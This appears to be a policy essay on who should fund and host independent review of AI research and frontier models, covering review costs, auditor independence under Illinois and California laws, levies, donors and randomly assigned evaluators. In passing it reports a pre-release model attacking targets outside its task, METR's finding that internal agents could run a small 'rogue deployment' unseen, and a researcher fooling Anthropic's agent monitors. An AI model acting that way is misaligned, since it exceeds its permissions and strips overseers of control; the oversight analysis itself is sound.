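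Reporting failures can reveal which successes a company has withheld. If a company reported every month which systems its models had tried and failed to break, and a famous system was missing one month, readers would guess that the models had broken it. Birch noticed in October that cryptography was missing from OpenAI's papers, even though nobody had designed those papers to be a complete list. Companies could avoid this by reporting each failure after a long fixed delay, or by giving the full record to a confidential panel that publishes only its overall view of each scheme. Either approach would make the reports less useful to someone choosing a cipher today, but they would still be much better than no reports.

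Access is easier to grant. A company could let named cryptographers use its strongest models on the company's computers, with the new safeguards switched off, under an agreement about how to report anything dangerous they find. The cryptographers could then try to improve the withheld attacks or find new ones, and judge the danger without relying on what the company chose to show them.

### When to publish the rest

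Security researchers who find a software flaw usually give the company time to fix it, often 90 days, before they publish. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme can't be patched, so people have to replace the scheme in every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own upgrades by mid-2027. The federal deadline is 2030, and hospitals and small firms may take longer.

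Upgrading encryption does not protect secrets that someone has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and a message from 2026 may still be sensitive in 2036. Publishing the methods in 2030 would expose whatever people sent before they upgraded. This is the best argument for a long delay, though it is weaker when the adversary is a state with the stored messages and good mathematicians, since that state will be looking for the weakness anyway.

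In December 2026, a single publication date would have been hard to choose well, and the companies did not give one. They could still have promised to reconsider publication at fixed intervals, say every six months, with independent cryptographers who have read the results, and to publish each decision and the reasons for it. Without such a promise, the weaknesses will stay secret until another group publishes them or the companies find it convenient to do so.

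## Who should pay for review and who should run it

Cryptographers who review a withheld attack every six months need paid time, a secure place to keep the files, and someone to organize the meetings. CIRG's members assessed Anthropic's lattice papers in a personal capacity. That is manageable for a few weeks but hard to keep up for years alongside a job.

In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone asked funders to support more permanent arrangements, including experts who would assess research proposals at researchers' request, possibly for a fee. They also wanted trial systems for vetting people who request sensitive material, and procedures for releasing research already considered risky. They thought this could make AI research more open, because organisations without a good procedure were withholding results. If bodies outside the laboratories managed the work, caution would not have to give a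 few research groups more power. They didn't estimate the cost or say who should pay it.

### What a year of review costs

Suppose a large conference receives 20,000 papers a year and its ordinary reviewers flag 2% of them, or 400 papers, as open to misuse. If three experts each spend six hours on every flagged paper, the extra review takes 7,200 hours. At $100 an hour, it costs $720,000 a year, or $1,800 per flagged paper and $36 per submission.

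The bill depends heavily on how many papers reviewers flag. NeurIPS reviewers flagged 3.8% in 2023, for ethical concerns of every kind, and at that rate the conference would pay about $1.37 million. It could save money by having one expert read each paper and calling in the other two only if that expert is worried. If the first readers clear half of the 400 papers, the bill falls from $720,000 to $480,000. But the conference would then rely on one person's judgement for each of those 200 papers, and at NeurIPS in 2021, pairs of ethics reviewers who read the same paper disagreed about a quarter of the time. None of these figures includes staff to organise the work or hear appeals.

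Much of the cost of testing a model, by contrast, is computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tasks in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service. They ran each combination once, but agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service test, the success rate could drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model.

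Those figures cover ordinary skills and leave out the testers' salaries. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes specialists, and sometimes a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. For one incident, the Hugging Face investigators accepted free model use worth about $400,000, more than half the conference's yearly bill.

The developer of a leading model can easily afford $36,000 of testing. Hugging Face estimates that training such a model costs $50 million to $100 million, so the testing adds less than 0.1 per cent. Outsiders can afford much less. One run of a popular test of general abilities can cost $2,829, which may be more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Without a subsidy, the companies that build the most capable models could become the only ones able to test them reliably.

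Some of the spending is avoidable. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because the earlier testers published only a score. If each tester published its full logs in a common format, the next could spend its money on new tests. This would work less well for dangerous abilities, since a log of a successful cyberattack is useful to attackers. Evaluators would have to share those logs only with each other.

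### Who picks the reviewer and who can stop the money

The six main sources of money for review differ in who chooses the reviewer and who can stop paying the reviewer after an unwelcome finding.

| Source of money | Who usually picks the reviewer | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' own time | Conference organisers | Each volunteer, by stopping |
| Fees from the reviewed company | The company | The company, by hiring someone else |
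| A levy paid to a regulator | The regulator | The legislature, or companies that leave |
| A public budget | The government | The government or legislature |
| Donors and industry funds | The donors, or managers they trust | The donors |
| An endowment | Its trustees | Nobody, until the money runs out |

Employers pay for the time that volunteer reviewers give. If each volunteer reviewed five papers, the limit NeurIPS set for its ethics reviewers in 2026, the imaginary conference would need 240 volunteers to produce its 1,200 reviews. Each would give 30 hours, worth $3,000 at the same rate. Universities and companies that can spare people for a week will supply most of the volunteers, so those institutions' views will count for more. The arrangement also gives reviewers no reason to stay. Someone who has learned over three summers to spot a dangerous speech paper can leave without notice,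 and the conference loses that experience.

Paying reviewers would probably make it easier to keep them and to insist on deadlines. It's less clear that they would judge papers better. The NeurIPS figures show that volunteers disagree with each other, but nobody seems to have given the same papers to a paid panel for comparison.

### When the reviewed company pays

The American states that have legislated on AI audits mostly let companies pay their own auditors. Illinois became the first to require independent audits of the large companies that build the most capable models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

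The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including by following its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not judge whether a model is safe to release and cannot stop a launch, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it.

To limit conflicts of interest, the legislators barred the auditor and the company from having any financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The Senate-passed version, published by the Illinois General Assembly, also requires the auditor to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. The company must let the auditor see everything the auditor reasonably needs, but it can make auditors read the material on its premises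 and forbid them to copy it.

These rules stop a company from paying more for a favorable report, but they still let it drop an auditor who writes an unfavorable one. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report in the second year puts $16 million of future income at risk, even though the fee for that year is safe. That risk can affect how the auditor phrases a doubtful finding, even if the two firms never discuss it.

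The company also controls what the state sees. Within 30 days it has to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and it makes the redactions itself. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the company has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but that no state body has an explicit right to it. Under the Senate's text, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but officials might have to start looking for violations in the redacted copy.

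California took a lighter approach in two laws that its governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. No company has to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary.

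A company might hire a verifier anyway, because a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from the company's AI. The audit isn't conclusive, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but a favorable one could still help a defendant. That gives companies a reason to look for the verifier most likely to approve them. The state's main protection is its power over which organizations are designated as verifiers. Officials must write procedures for suspending a verifier and consider conflicts of interest when writing them. Verifiers must also report each year on funding changes that bear on their independence.

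The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law. From 2029 they must register with the state, and the registration fee can't exceed what the scheme costs to run. Auditors may not audit a system they helped build. They must also tell the company what they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. That rule would have suited the Hugging Face investigation, though the law doesn't require the company to publish the gaps.

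The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. Financial auditing has a stricter rule. Since 2002, an American accounting firm has generally been unable to audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year. Auditors are probably more tempted by such jobs in AI, where the companies they audit are also some of the best-paying employers for their skills.

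There is little evidence on how company funding affects AI evaluation. In one case, Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced a striking score on the test. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that the score was inflated. But when readers first saw the score, they thought the test was independent.

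### Levies and what the payers get for them

A levy also takes money from the reviewed companies, but the regulator employs the reviewers and decides who handles each case. The US Food and Drug Administration has worked this way since 1992. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the agency approved it. The fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. They let it hire many more reviewers, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one.

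Companies can't choose their reviewers or withhold the fee, but they influence what the agency promises in return. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry, including how quickly it should reach decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems after approval than drugs approved at other times. Agency staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines the companies negotiated, so a levy for AI review should pay for staff without promising speed in return.

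American banking shows the risk of levies with few payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could switch regulators by changing its type of charter. In 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the office. A single bank, Washington Mutual, was paying more than a tenth of the office's budget. The bank collapsed in 2008, and two years later Congress voted to abolish the office.

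An AI levy would have even fewer payers. Illinois already has a small one, at least in the Senate's text, under which each large frontier developer pays a share of the state's cost of running the Act. That money pays for the officials who receive the reports, not the auditors. If a state extended the levy to cover audits, and five developers split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $2 million. If one of them stopped operating there, the others' shares would rise to $2.5 million. That risk would give officials an uncomfortable reason to keep every developer happy. Developers would find it much harder to escape a national levy.

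### Public budgets and the week the CVE contract ran out

Publicly funded reviewers need nothing from the companies except access. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute has published findings that no developer would choose to advertise, including that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its task.

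Ministers can still change what a government institute studies. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small sum compared with what one developer spends on training a model. Neither government closed its institute, but researchers who had planned several years of work on bias had to find another sponsor.

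Funding can also stop for reasons unrelated to the work. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue numbers each publicly known software flaw, so that the people who find it, fix it and install the fix know they mean the same one. Coordinated disclosure depends on it. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day.

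The cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. It later said the problem had been contract administration, not a shortage of funds. By then several board members had announced a new foundation so that the catalogue would no longer depend on a single government sponsor. The following month the European Union opened its own database of flaws, which it had been preparing for some time.

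A lapse would not have erased the existing entries, but defenders around the world might have lost a common way to number new flaws. A lapse at a body that holds withheld research could be worse, because someone would have to guard or destroy the files on the day the staff left. IBBIS, which holds Microsoft's protein data, has planned for this by arranging for a trusted successor. Any host of dangerous files should do the same before it accepts the first one, and should keep enough money in reserve for the handover.

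### Donors, industry funds and endowments

METR refuses company money more strictly than most evaluators. It takes no payment for testing models before release and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR says its money comes from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It does make heavy use of the companies' models without paying for them.

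This independence is expensive because METR has to hire people who could work at the laboratories instead. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to understand how companies train their models in order to judge increasingly complicated safety arguments.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes review that donors paid for. In early 2026 METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study their most capable internal models together. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and managed to disable or fool it with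 modest effort. An auditor hired by one of the companies would have found it much harder to study all four.

Refusing company money doesn't remove every link to the companies. METR receives access and computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which either company could withdraw. It has also received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. There is no evidence that these links have softened METR's findings, and the results of the monitoring test at Anthropic were unflattering. But much of the private money that supports work on AI risk belongs to people who made it in technology or invested in AI companies, so a rule about employees' donations can remove only some of these links.

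Donors can also disappear. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the staff of its charitable fund, which had become a major supporter of AI safety research, resigned. They warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Depending on one healthy donor is a milder form of the same problem. Many people rely on Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including a single grant of $22.7 million. Epoch could lose much of its budget if Coefficient Giving's priorities changed.

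Companies can pool their gifts so that no single one pays a given researcher. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for independent research, including research on ways to test models. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, later took over. Researchers now apply for grants to a body whose members build the models under study. The companies can also let the fund run down without refusing any applications.

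A large enough endowment solves the problem of donors who change their minds. A fund that spends 4% of its value each year needs $18 million to cover the conference's $720,000. At the same rate, a body that tested ten models a year at $500,000 each would need $125 million. The $500,000 is a guess that allows for salaries and laboratory work as well as computing. Microsoft's endowment for IBBIS pays for a much smaller job than this testing.

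Meta's trust for its Oversight Board is sometimes held up as a model. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The board spends the principal, not just the interest, so it will eventually need more money, and Meta will then have the kind of leverage the trust was meant to remove. Still, the board is more independent from year to year than an auditor on an annual contract.

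### Where to put the reviewers

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how biology divides laboratory safety among several institutions. A specialist body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assigns microorganisms to risk levels. Each laboratory has an officer who enforces the rules for its level, and local officials carry out inspections, usually without a fixed date. AI review also combines several jobs, and the institutions that could run it are good at different ones.

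A conference is the natural place to review papers, because authors already submit their papers there and want to get in. But its chairs change every year, so it would be a bad place to store dangerous files for a decade. A university has lawyers, a payroll and experts in almost every subject, which is how Stanford could start its panel quickly. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from the grants its staff win. Several universities could share a board, but they would have to agree on who employs the staff and who pays if someone sues.

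A new non-profit can choose its own rules and start fast. CIRG's website appeared a day before its first assessment. But a new body has little authority and has to raise money every year. A new non-profit is probably most useful for vetting people who want access to withheld material, as IBBIS does.

Standards bodies are better at writing rules than at applying them. NIST took about eight years, from 2016 to 2024, to choose and publish its first post-quantum encryption standards. People trust those standards in large part because of the long public contest, but a decision about a model can't wait that long. Auditors still badly need such standards. AB 1405 requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that there may not be any. Companies often have many seats on the committees that write technical standards,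 so those standards could be lenient, which would weaken every audit that uses them.

A government agency is the only one of these hosts that can compel a developer to cooperate. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have published minimum standards and tougher ones for systems that go well beyond the legal requirements. The final law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which also contains the state's technology department. That saves the cost of a new institution, but the agency has many other duties, and AI safety may not get its best people or much of its director's attention.

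An international body could in principle follow models across borders. The World Health Organization did something similar in 2012, when it gathered experts to discuss the bird-flu papers. But an international body depends on its members. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, the organisation cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. For now, such a body could usefully compare tests and agree on a common scale of danger, which would cost little and wouldn't require any government to give up control.

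If these hosts split the jobs, each can assume that another is watching. A speech laboratory could get its university board's approval for a paper while its start-up sells the model, and neither host would see the whole project. The hosts would need at least a shared, confidential register of the cases they have considered.

### Letting the company pay but not choose

Whoever hosts the review, most proposals for AI audits rely on company money, since the companies have plenty of it and the risk is theirs. The main proposed reform is to let companies pay for audits without letting them choose the auditors. The best evidence for it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and published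 the results in 2013.

The researchers randomly divided the study's 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this second group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants later polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor and how much from the repeat measurements.

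A similar scheme for AI might work like this:

1. Developers pay into a pool according to their size.
2. An agency or non-profit keeps a list of qualified evaluators and their declared ties.
3. When a developer is about to finish a model, the host assigns an evaluator from the list at a fixed fee.
4. The developer can object for a stated reason, such as that the evaluator's parent company is a competitor.
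5. A second evaluator repeats part of the work on a random sample of cases.

If reviewing a model cost $500,000, reviewing ten models a year and repeating one of those reviews in full would cost $5.5 million, and five developers of equal size would pay $1.1 million each. The pool could also pay for computing at the normal price, so evaluators would no longer depend on free tokens from the company they are testing.

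Few organisations could do the work, though. Gujarat had enough auditors to make a random draw worthwhile. If only four groups in the world can assess a leading model and two have ties to its developer, the host can draw from only two, and each of those may have staff inside a competing laboratory. The pool could pay to train more evaluators, but they would take years to become good at the work, and the laboratories would try to hire the best of them.

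Repeating the work is also harder than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number. Two careful teams can run the same tests on a model and still disagree about whether it gives a terrorist meaningful help, so the host couldn't tell a lenient evaluator from one who honestly read the evidence differently. Checks would work best on questions with a clear answer, such as whether the evaluator tested a version of the model without refusals or reported every test it ran.

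The law that creates the pool would also have to give evaluators a right to documents and a right to say publicly when a company refuses to provide one, because choosing the evaluator doesn't settle what the evaluator may see and publish. Without a right to documents, an evaluator from the pool would still have had to ask OpenAI for more transcripts in August. The voluntary arrangements of 2026, including the external auditor in the White House accord, give no outsider such a legal right.

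The pool also needs a law requiring companies to join, because those that join voluntarily can leave after the first harsh report, just as they can change auditors now. Federal legislators from both parties have discussed independent audits in a draft called the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper. Illinois or California could act sooner by requiring every developer that does business in the state to contribute. A group that posts its weights from abroad and sells nothing in the state would pay nothing and get no evaluator, so the state would have to pay to test that group's models after they were already available to download.
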